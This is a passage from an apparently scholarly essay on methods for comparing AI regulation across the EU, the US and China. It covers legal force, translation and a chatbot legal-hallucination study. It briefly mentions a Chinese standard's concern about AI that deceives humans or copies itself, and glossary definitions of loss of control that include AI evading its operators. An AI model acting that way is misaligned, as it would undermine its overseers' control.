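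Michaels answers that the presumption is much weaker than its critics suppose. It is only that if two societies have the same problem, each will have some institution that deals with it. The institutions may differ in every other way. He accepts that this makes the presumption partly a tautology, because institutions that don't address the problem were never candidates for comparison.

In that weak form, the presumption of similarity can't count as evidence that laws converge, but it is still useful as an instruction to search for equivalents. If AIR 2024 had presumed similarity, it would have looked in defamation law before marking reputation as a Chinese concern. The search needs a stopping point, so a team might agree in advance to check private law, criminal law, data protection and sector rules, and to report "no equivalent found" if it finds nothing in any of the four.

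### Rules that serve aims others do not share

Zweigert and Kötz tried to limit the presumption to areas of law that moral and political views barely affect, such as contract. Brand doubts that any area is so free of politics, since consumer protection is now part of contract law itself. Moral and political views certainly affect AI rules. For example, AIR 2024's heading "Disrupting Social Order," which applies only to China, reflects a view of public order that the EU and the United States don't fully share.

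Reputation law offers a sharper example. China's Civil Code makes people liable for damaging the reputation of "heroes and martyrs" where this harms the public interest, and serious cases are crimes. These provisions protect an official account of national history as well as the memory of individuals. The United States has no equivalent, and the First Amendment would almost certainly bar one.

Michaels suggests moving to a more general problem when a specific one turns out not to be universal. Here, one could ask how states protect an account of the past that they consider essential, which would bring Germany's criminal law against Holocaust denial into the comparison. But the German law punishes the denial of documented genocide, while the Chinese provisions protect the standing of figures whom the state honours. Grouping both under "historical speech" would make them comparable but leave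 out most of what matters about them.

The problem chosen as the point of comparison can be too abstract or too specific. A problem as abstract as "the stability of society" is of little use for comparing particular rules, while protecting shareholders is a problem only where capital markets exist. There may be no level of abstraction between these extremes at which the comparison is both fair and informative. The researcher should then record that one system pursues an aim the others don't, and leave the other systems' columns in the table empty.

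### Concepts and toolboxes

Brand's own method, which he calls conceptual comparison, makes no claim about what laws are for. The researcher starts with a set of facts, finds the institutions that deal with them in one legal system, and breaks those institutions down into their structure and consequences. After repeating this for other systems, the researcher builds a concept from the properties the institutions share. The researcher waits until this concept is built before comparing each real institution with it and bringing in the institution's history, purpose and culture.

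Only some of the properties that accompany the concept define it. Brand's main example is lesser forms of protection for inventions. The German *Gebrauchsmuster*, the petty patent and the innovation patent share certain defining properties to different degrees, and he grades each one accordingly. If two institutions differ substantially in either structure or consequences, they belong to separate concepts. He would therefore separate a criminal offence from an administrative one even if both concerned the same conduct.

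Under this rule, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work could not share a category with its conditional permission elsewhere. But someone still has to decide which properties are defining, and starting with one system can reintroduce home bias. Brand's ultimate goal is a network of concepts for every legal institution in every jurisdiction, which he himself calls "Herculean".

The two methods suit different purposes. A functional comparison groups tort law with insurance because both compensate accident victims, and someone who wants to understand how a country treats victims needs to see them together. Brand's method separates them because they work differently, and a compliance officer who has to buy a policy or prepare for a lawsuit needs that separation.

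Van Hoecke therefore recommends a "toolbox" instead of a fixed route, so that researchers can choose and combine methods to suit their aim. He also warns that two systems may reach the same practical result by accident, which can hide deeper differences in their concepts. Oderkerk (2025), in *Methods of Comparative Legal Research*, puts more weight on procedure and treats a methodology as a set of steps to take in a certain order. There are good reasons to combine methods when comparing AI rules, using a functional question to find the rules and then something like Brand's list of properties to record them.

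### Testing models with the same problem in three cities

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, used the functional method to find out whether chatbots know the law of some places better than that of others. They gave the models the same practical problems and varied only the city. Asking about every statute in each place would not have given a fair comparison, because the bodies of legislation differ in size and subject.

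The study took 100 requests for help from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The researchers rewrote each request as a short scenario and removed words that revealed its origin, such as "DMV", the American vehicle licensing office. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, cite a law and summarise it. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept the most frequent response.

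Two lawyers compared the 900 responses with the actual laws. They called a summary a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects but not all, and a major one if it was worse. On the 201 responses both labelled, their agreement corrected for chance was 0.66, which researchers usually describe as substantial. The last column below gives the error rate recalculated without the 86 responses stating that no written law applied, which Curran and colleagues included in the total but did not count as errors.

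| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Any, without "no law" responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The differences between cities are too large to be due to chance, and the cities rank in the same order in every column. The ranking of the models changes from column to column. Gemini gave 75 of the 86 "no law" responses, and leaving them out raises its error rate from 53% to 71%, by far the highest of the three models.

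Curran and colleagues suspect that models do better on larger jurisdictions because more has been written about them online. The Sydney results offer some support. Of the responses that cited Australia's national employment statute, 39% contained hallucinations, compared with 100% of those that cited the state's tenancy statute. But the form of the law may also matter. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, many of them large Californian codes, compared with 78 for London. The right law may be easier to name where there are fewer to choose from.

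One weakness is that the scenarios came from a forum whose users are mostly American, and deleting "DMV" does not change which problems Americans bring to a lawyer. This could explain some of Los Angeles's advantage. A stronger study would draw a third of the scenarios from each city and test all of them in all three cities. The scoring was also less functional than the questions, because the lawyers checked whether the model had summarised a cited law correctly, not whether its advice would have solved the person's problem. The team did confirm that in all but 22 cases the answer addressed the question and the summary appeared to support it.

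### Starting from what an AI agent does

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The AI Act doesn't define "agent", so a company can't find its duties by looking up the term. The paper advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

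They sort common agents into nine groups, such as customer service, recruitment and healthcare, and list for each the concrete actions and the EU rules that those actions trigger. Two agents built the same way can be subject to very different duties. One that screens CVs falls into the AI Act's high-risk class, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties under the Act. Many of the rules triggered are outside the Act. Handling customer records triggers the GDPR, and taking payments triggers payment services law.

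This is the first step of functional comparison, carried out within a single legal system. "Ranks candidates" and "processes refunds" describe actions that a lawyer in Beijing or Sacramento would recognise, so another researcher could keep the list of actions and add columns for Chinese and American law. The researcher would first need to check the groups, because Nannini and colleagues chose them with EU rules in view and may have missed an action that matters only under Chinese law.

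The inventory of affected people is easy to neglect because it includes people who never use the system. A provider that listed only external actions might record almost nothing for a chatbot that just answers questions. If the chatbot made a false statement about someone, that person would appear only in the inventory of affected people.

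## Selecting the rules and recording their legal force

A researcher who starts from a practical problem still has to decide which laws to search. For example, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* called replacing staff with software "prohibited" under the American executive order of 2023, which never banned it. The paper also left out older laws that give workers some protection in all three jurisdictions it compares.

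### Why a search for "AI" is not enough

The federal WARN Act of 1988 makes most US employers with at least 100 workers give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. An EU directive of 1998 makes employers consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer that wants to lay off 20 or more people must explain why to the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead, and report its plan to the labour authorities. These laws apply when software takes over the work, although none of them mentions AI or forbids the layoffs. A researcher who reads only texts with "AI" in the title will therefore miss most of the law on the subject.

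Nannini and colleagues apply EU laws on cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability to AI agents, and these laws don't have "AI" in their titles either.

AIR 2024 looked beyond titles when selecting documents, but unevenly. A title search for "artificial intelligence" would miss four of its eight government documents: the GDPR and three of the Chinese texts. The selection therefore includes some general law from the EU and China but none from the United States.

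A title search also includes non-binding texts, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It systematically overstates regulatory activity in countries that write AI statutes and understates it in countries that rely on general law and lawsuits.

### Setting like beside like

A fair selection covers the same layers of law in every jurisdiction: general statutes, AI-specific statutes, the rules agencies make under them, standards, and official guidance. If a layer is empty, the researcher should report that and not fill the gap with a text from another layer. For example, an executive order contains a president's instructions to the executive branch, so it should not stand in for a statute in a comparison with the AI Act.

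The level of government also matters. American states make much of the law that affects companies, so the closest match for an EU law is often a state law. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models have counterparts in California, New York and Illinois, and its high-risk rules have one in Colorado. Layoffs in Europe are largely governed by national law, so researchers need to look at a particular country, such as Germany or France, and not at EU law alone. It makes sense to start at the level with the power to deal with the problem, then check the levels above and below for laws that override or add to the rules found there.

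The criterion for including texts can also bias the result. AIR 2024 left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because they were too general to add new categories. This is harmless if the aim is to collect as many risks as possible, but it makes any statement about how many companies cover a given risk unreliable, because the companies with the least detailed policies have been excluded.

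Their reason for leaving out frontier safety frameworks was better. They wanted company prohibitions comparable to binding government ones. But on the government side they included recitals and an executive order that they describe as "largely" imposing voluntary requirements.

### A scale of legal force

The scale below rates a provision by its effect on a private company. A document can contain provisions at several levels, so rating each provision is safer than rating the whole document. Company policies are not on the scale because they bind customers by contract.

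| Level | Effect on a company | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It must comply, and an authority can penalise it if it doesn't | Statute or regulation |
| 4 | It may ignore the text, but following it brings a legal or regulatory advantage | Harmonised standard |
| 3 | The text explains a binding rule without adding a duty | Official guidance, recital |
| 2 | The text instructs government bodies, and reaches the company only through them | Executive order |
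| 1 | The text recommends something or states an aim | Voluntary framework |
| 0 | The text has no force | Draft, revoked order |

The levels describe only formal force, so a level 1 framework that every large customer demands may change a company's behaviour more than a level 5 duty that nobody enforces.

### The EU in late 2026

The AI Act is at level 5, but only some of it applies so far. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as amended in July 2026:

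- 2 February 2025: the original bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose AI models
- 2 August 2026: transparency duties, and the start of enforcement for the rules that already applied
- 2 December 2026: the new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material
- 2 December 2027: duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment
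- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate

Whether a rule applies can also depend on when a system went on the market. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. A CV-sorting tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to an identical tool launched in January 2028. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

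The general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, is at level 4. The European Commission states that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those in the Act. A company that signs the code can prove compliance by following it, and officials will focus on whether it does. Other companies must prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code's practical weight therefore differs from company to company, which a table does not show if it only marks the code as "voluntary".

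Harmonised standards will also be at level 4 once they are published in the Official Journal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that publication there triggers the presumption of conformity. A draft standard is at level 0, even if companies already follow it closely.

A voluntary promise can rise to level 5. Since the July amendments, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can accept commitments that a company under its supervision offers during an investigation, make them binding, and fine the company if it breaks them. Commission guidelines stay at level 3, though under the amended Act, member states are to take them into account when they set and enforce penalties.

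### The United States in late 2026

The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, records that Executive Order 14148 revoked President Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Brightmine's *Trump's Executive Orders* describes a further order telling agencies to suspend or revise actions they had taken under Biden's order. Researchers relying on Biden-era guidance should look up each document separately, because revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel regulations that agencies made under a statute.

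The main federal text on advanced models is now Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing, and that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The order is therefore at level 2.

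Most binding American duties for AI developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028. All three laws also have rules on reporting incidents.

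Colorado's 2024 law aims to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than to regulate frontier models. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 and have repeatedly reconsidered its content. A researcher who quotes the 2024 text may therefore describe duties that no company has ever had. Both the wording and the date need to come from the legislature's current version.

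A December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws (Holland & Knight, *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)*). The task force can sue, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the state laws stay at level 5 unless a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them or the states change them.

### China in late 2026

China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and are at level 5, although their title calls them "interim". The labelling measures are also at level 5. Since September 2025 they have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and others hidden in the file's data. Government departments issued both sets of measures, which rank below statutes.

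The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is a statute and so outranks them. But its new article on AI mostly says that the state will support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. That puts the article at level 2, while many of the law's other articles are at level 5. Companies therefore learn the least about what to do with their AI from the highest-ranking of these Chinese texts.

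GB/T 45654-2025 sets security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, since mandatory standards have only "GB". It still belongs at level 4 because officials use its requirements to decide whether to accept a service's filing, which many public chatbots must complete before launch.

Finding the right version can be hard, and an English-speaking researcher could easily have coded a draft of the standard by mistake. Georgetown University's think tank CSET (2025) published an English translation of a May 2024 draft in December 2024. China finalised the text in April 2025 and announced it two months later. At the end of 2025, CSET was still translating the final version and had found no public full text for two related standards on training data.

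The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee helped to issue in September 2025, is at level 1. It groups AI risks and suggests responses to them. Its groups are easy to reuse in a taxonomy, but a category found only in the Framework has no binding Chinese source.

The table places each of these instruments on the scale. A blank cell means only that none of them belongs there.

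| Level | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, applying now | AI Act: bans, transparency, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | Generative AI measures, labelling measures |
| 5, from a later date | AI Act: high-risk duties | New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | |
| 5, check current text and date | | Colorado's AI law | |
| 4 | General-purpose AI code | | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| 3 | Recitals, Commission guidelines | | |
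| 2 | | Executive Order 14409 | AI article of the Cybersecurity Law |
| 1 | | NIST risk framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
| 0 | Draft standards | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Basic Security Requirements (2024) |

### Did the 2023 order prohibit worker displacement?

AIR 2024 bases its "prohibited" label on a sentence in section 2 of the order, which the government published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The sentence states that AI "should not be deployed" in ways that harm workers, but doesn't specify who must refrain from doing so. The only "shall" that applies to it is at the start of the section, and requires federal agencies to follow eight principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" when they carry out the order.

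Section 6, on workers, required the president's economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market. It also required the Secretary of Labor to report on how programmes such as unemployment insurance could help people who lose their jobs to AI, and to publish best practices for employers. Other agencies then had to "consider" encouraging employers to adopt those practices.

The Secretary also had to issue guidance to remind employers who monitor staff with AI that they must still pay for all hours worked. The duty to pay binds private companies, but it comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 and concerns wages rather than job displacement. A company that replaced its entire call centre with a chatbot in 2024 would not have violated the order.

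A president can't create such a ban alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. An order can bind private companies only where it draws on such a power. Elsewhere, Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on national defence, to make companies report on very large models and computing clusters. For models, the initial threshold was generally more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The order also told the Commerce Department to use an emergency powers statute to propose rules that would make cloud companies report certain foreign customers. Presidents also have some power over the terms of federal contracts, but on AI and work this order asked only for guidance to contractors on non-discriminatory hiring.

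AIR 2024 also overstates the part of the order that did bind companies. It says that developers above the threshold would face "mandatory risk mitigation measures including red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The order required these developers to report the results of such tests and describe any safety measures they had taken, which is a much weaker duty than having to take such measures.

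The sentence about workers was therefore at level 2 until January 2025 and has been at level 0 since then. In 2024, a researcher could fairly have coded it as "the US government disapproves of this". That coding is useful evidence of policy, but it is no basis for testing whether a model or a company obeys the law.

### Sacco's legal formants

Even a correct reading of the text may not give the rule that people live under. The Italian comparatist Rodolfo Sacco argued in 1991 that a legal system has several "legal formants" on a question rather than a single rule. These include the statute, the courts' decisions and the scholars' accounts, and they can disagree. The French Civil Code, for instance, requires a notary for any deed of gift, but French courts have long upheld gifts handed over without one. Scholars reconcile the two by saying that the code regulates deeds, and a gift by hand needs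 none. A comparatist who read only the code would get French practice wrong, and might miss the tension between the code and the courts by relying only on the scholars.

Sacco advises recording each formant separately instead of deciding too early which one is "the" rule. Worker displacement in China shows why. The Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone, with notice or extra pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. It doesn't specify whether automation counts as such a change. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company switched to AI and dismissed a man who had collected map data. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not a major change in objective circumstances. One arbitration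 doesn't settle Chinese law, but it bears more directly on replacing a worker with AI than anything in the American order.

For AI rules, the formants should include regulators' guidance and enforcement, because courts have decided few cases so far. Guidance on the EU's general-purpose model rules shows how far practice can differ from the text. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The AI Office expects to continue these discussions and to use its formal powers when they fail. A provider in Europe may therefore receive questions and requests for changes long before a fine, so counting only fines would understate enforcement.

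Recitals show a smaller gap of the same kind, because authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. A researcher should not count recitals as duties, but should consult them when the meaning of an article is in doubt.

The American order of June 2026 has the widest gap between text and practice. It disclaims mandatory licensing, but ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its own models at the government's request. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny. In October 2026,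 Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

The department's conduct doesn't contradict the order's text, because the order states only that its own section authorises no licensing, and export controls rest on a different law. But a researcher who coded the order alone would report that American developers are free to release what they like. The order should stay at level 2, with a note on what officials have done and under which law.

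AIR 2024 is a scholarly account, and its use of "prohibited" illustrates a risk specific to the scholarly formant. Readers may mistake such a statement for the law once enough papers repeat it.

### The record each text needs

Before coding the provisions, the researcher should fill in a short record for each one. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a public dataset of AI laws and policies, is a good starting point. It marks the 2023 order as defunct and as applying mainly to government, so readers can see that the order is not a current ban on companies. The table adds a few more fields and completes them for three provisions.

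| | 2023 order, sentence on workers | AI Act, CV-sorting software | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Federal Register, 1 November 2023 | As amended in July 2026 | Final text, April 2025 |
| In force | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Since 1 November 2025 |
| Official language | English | 24 languages | Chinese |
| Addressee | Federal agencies | Providers and deployers | Providers of generative AI services |
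| Level | 2, now 0 | 5 from December 2027 | 4 |
| Enforcer | None outside the executive branch | National market surveillance authorities | Internet regulator, when it reviews services |

The version needs the most care, because official pages change while keeping the same title. An older copy of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2027 for the Act's full roll-out, but the current page gives 2 August 2028. The record should therefore include a saved copy of the page and the date the researcher read it. For a translated text, it should also identify the translator and the exact version of the original, since a draft and the final standard can have almost the same name in English.

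## Reading rules across languages and legal cultures

Most people outside China who compare its AI standards read them in English, although only the Chinese text is authoritative. Even a careful translation can lose meaning in three ways. A word may have no single English counterpart. A legal term may refer to an institution that the reader's country lacks. And a phrase may be easy to translate but mean little to readers who don't know how officials apply it.

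A translator can flag an ambiguous word, but it takes a lawyer to explain an institution that the reader's legal system lacks, and only evidence of what officials have done can show how they use a vague phrase. Coders assign rules to risk categories based on the translated wording, so even a defensible choice between two English words can move a Chinese rule from one category to another.

### Ānquán: safety, security or both

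The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". In English-language work on AI, "safety" usually refers to accidents and harmful behaviour by a system, and "security" to protection against people who attack or abuse it.

For this reason the Basic Security Requirements of 2024, which GB/T 45654-2025 replaced, have two English titles. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that drafted them, used "security" in its English title. CSET titled its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its translators explain in a note that they mostly chose "safety" because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

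Other translators of *ānquán* have made every possible choice, as the titles below show.

| Chinese document | Who chose the English | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 standard, February 2024 | TC260 | Security |
| The same standard | CSET | Safety |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | TC260 | Safety |
| White paper from CAICT, a government think tank | DigiChina, 2019 | Security |
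| CAICT research report, 2025 | ChinAI | Safety/Security |
| Pledge by 17 Chinese AI companies, December 2024 | The signatories | Safety and security |

TC260 used "security" for its standard and "safety" for a framework it published about six months later. The framework's English text, which a European standards project reprinted as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), has "safety" in its title, but its first principle commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses one word in its title, while ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* keeps both, which is clumsy but more accurate.

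The standard's list of 31 risks consists mostly of content that a model should not produce, such as discriminatory statements, infringements of other people's rights and violations of "core socialist values". A coder who sees "security requirements" will probably think of hacking instead. AIR 2024's heading for security risks covers attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and almost nothing on the list belongs there. A coder who sees "safety requirements" will come closer but may expect accidents rather than content that incites subversion.

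CSET's translators render 安全风险 (*ānquán fēngxiǎn*) as "safety risks" in the standard's list of 31, but as "security risks" where the standard mentions malware and biological weapons. Anyone who searches the translation for "security risks" will find the references to malware and weapons but miss the list.

In official Chinese usage, "safe/secure" also covers the security of the state and the Communist Party. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, cites the analyst Matt Sheehan on the stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". He says the Party has historically used it mainly to refer to national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems.

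Observers disagree about how far this has changed. Some Western researchers saw the companies' pledge of December 2024 as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need to prevent catastrophes. Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubts this agreement exists. He points out that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards that took effect in November 2025, which put political security first. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Two named none and praised the government's work, and the third named some but added similar praise.

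Asking three models one question gives little evidence about an industry, and a company can help write a censorship standard and still worry about catastrophic accidents. The 2024 standard covers both concerns, since it also tells providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans or copy itself. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the first draft of the national standard left out such long-term risks. The only reliable way to tell what *ānquán* covers in a document is to read the accompanying list of risks.

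通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*) causes similar trouble. It can mean "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence", which often implies far more capable systems. If a translator chooses "general-purpose AI", a Chinese policy on the subject will seem to match the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. If the translator chooses "artificial general intelligence", the same policy will seem to be a response to technology the drafters expect in the future.

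### Bèi'àn: a filing that officials can refuse

Providers of many Chinese AI services must complete a procedure called 备案 (*bèi'àn*), literally "putting on record". Specialists usually translate it as "filing", but "registration" and "licensing" are also common.

Chinese law uses a separate term for a licence, 许可 (*xǔkě*), and a 2003 statute governs how officials create and grant licences. The measures on generative AI refer to both filing and licences. Article 17 requires certain providers to file, while Article 23 requires a licence where another law or regulation demands one.

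Registration, or 登记 (*dēngjì*), is a lighter procedure for applications that only call a model another company has already filed. By the end of 2024 the internet regulator had counted 302 filings of generative AI services, and its local offices had counted 105 registrations. A researcher who translates *bèi'àn* (filing) as "registration" needs a different word for *dēngjì* to keep the two procedures distinct.

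Officials ask much more of public chatbots than the text of the filing rules suggests. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts. But under the 2024 standard, TC260 expected providers to assess their own service and submit the report when they filed. It also told them not to build on another company's foundation model unless that model was on file. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a review by the regulator as a condition of offering generative AI to the public, and the China Media Project likewise reports that a model must meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch.

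For a company, an office that can keep a product off the market by declining to record it is close to a licensing authority. But the two differ in law, and the difference matters to a company that has waited months for its filing to be recorded, because the licensing statute gives applicants deadlines, reasons for a refusal and a route of appeal.

The English word largely decides what the rule gets compared with:

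- "Licensing" puts China among countries that require approval before release, and at the opposite pole from the American order of June 2026, which disclaims mandatory licensing.
- "Registration" puts the rule beside the EU's database of high-risk AI systems. There the provider enters its own details, and the law generally requires no official to approve the entry.
- "Filing" suggests paperwork, and a coder might well put it under transparency.

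"Filing, with official review before launch" is longer than any of these but would prevent a coder's worst mistakes. It also describes practice at a particular time, so it needs a date.

### Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity"

Article 17 requires filing only from providers of services 具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力 (*jùyǒu yúlùn shǔxìng huòzhě shèhuì dòngyuán nénglì*), which translators usually render as "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". Each word has an English equivalent, but an English reader can hardly tell from the whole phrase which services it covers.

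The phrase comes from rules that the internet regulator and the police ministry issued in 2018. The rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take part in particular activities. This last part mostly repeats the term it is supposed to define, so officials have wide discretion to decide what it means.

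In practice, general-purpose chatbots for the public go through filing, as the hundreds of completed filings suggest. A researcher could not have learned this from a dictionary, because a chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not obviously a forum, and a narrow reading of the 2018 list would leave it out. The practice does not settle whether a company such as a washing-machine maker must file for a chatbot that answers questions about its products. For that, a researcher would have to ask a Chinese lawyer or the local office of the regulator.

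The political associations of the words are also hard to translate. Chinese officials speak of public opinion as something for the authorities to guide, and of social mobilisation as something the state does, for example in an epidemic. To an English reader, a service with "social mobilization capacity" may sound like a tool for organising protests.

A coder with that impression might file the phrase under AIR 2024's "Disrupting Social Order", beside the bans on inciting unlawful assemblies. A freer translation, such as "services that can influence large numbers of people", suggests a comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is a better match, although the EU rule depends on how many users a service has and the Chinese rule on what the service could do.

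The phrase determines who has to file and undergo an assessment. It doesn't prohibit any content, and neither match makes it a risk category. In a coding sheet, it belongs in the addressee column.

### Twenty terms in Munich

Experts on military AI have faced the same difficulty in talks between the United States and China. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In a Brookings event transcript (2025), a speaker recalled that the participants found early on that they had no shared definitions of key terms, which limited how precisely they could understand each other.

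The two teams wrote separate, parallel glossaries, although China Daily reported the result as "a shared glossary". Separate glossaries were probably the better choice, because a single agreed definition would have hidden the differences that the teams wanted to find. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told the newspaper that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently".

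The first glossaries appeared in 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the Chinese and American sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine terms the American side defined, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), include catastrophic risk, AI controllability, strategic stability and dual-use technology. The Chinese side then defined "loss of control" in December 2025, and the American side did so in January 2026.

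The table pairs the two definitions of loss of control with four pairs from the 2024 glossaries.

| Term | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee an AI system | A system doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions by operators, enough information to judge lawfulness, a tested weapon and trained staff | A person confirms critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike |
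| Decision point | A place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision | Nearest Chinese idea: how a commander reaches a decision after receiving orders |
| Transparency | How much information about a system is available to individuals | People can understand and trust how a system works, without harm to national interests |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it | Two classes, "unacceptable" and "acceptable" |

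The Chinese definition of "loss of control" is considerably broader than the American one, although the term looks like the easiest of these to share. Read literally, the Chinese definition covers a system that misses its intended goal even if its operators can still switch it off. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also lists extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as a form of loss of control. An American coder would call that misuse, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asked. A shared "loss of control" category would therefore contain a chatbot answering a terrorist's question in the Chinese column and an AI system evading its operators in the American one.

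The entry's definition is broad partly because, according to Tsinghua CISS, Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of 失控 (*shīkòng*). The entry therefore starts from the ordinary meaning of "control" and treats any failure to achieve control as a loss of it. It also borrows two tests that lawyers use in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group, which help establish who is responsible for the group's acts. Applied to AI, these tests seem better suited to deciding who should answer for a system's behaviour than to deciding whether anyone can stop it.

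The definitions of autonomous weapons have the largest practical consequences. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) takes its two classes of autonomous weapon from a Chinese government paper. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate and able to expand its own functions by learning. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside that class but still be autonomous in the American sense. A table that recorded both countries as favouring limits on "autonomous weapons" would therefore greatly overstate their agreement.

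Tsinghua CISS also identifies terms that don't match exactly. It describes "meaningful human control" as a scholars' concept, not an official military term, and gives "command relationship" as the Chinese idea most similar to "chain of command." A legal comparison could usefully label a translation "nearest term" when it has no equivalent.

Definitions can also surprise readers who share a language. Philosophers usually reserve the term "existential risk" for human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Brookings defines it as a risk that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, so an event could meet this definition and leave most people unharmed.

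### Twenty-four equally authentic texts

China publishes English versions of some rules, but they have no legal force. The EU publishes the AI Act in 24 languages, and all versions are equally authentic, so a court in Lisbon can't treat the Portuguese text as a mere translation of the English, even though the negotiators worked largely in English.

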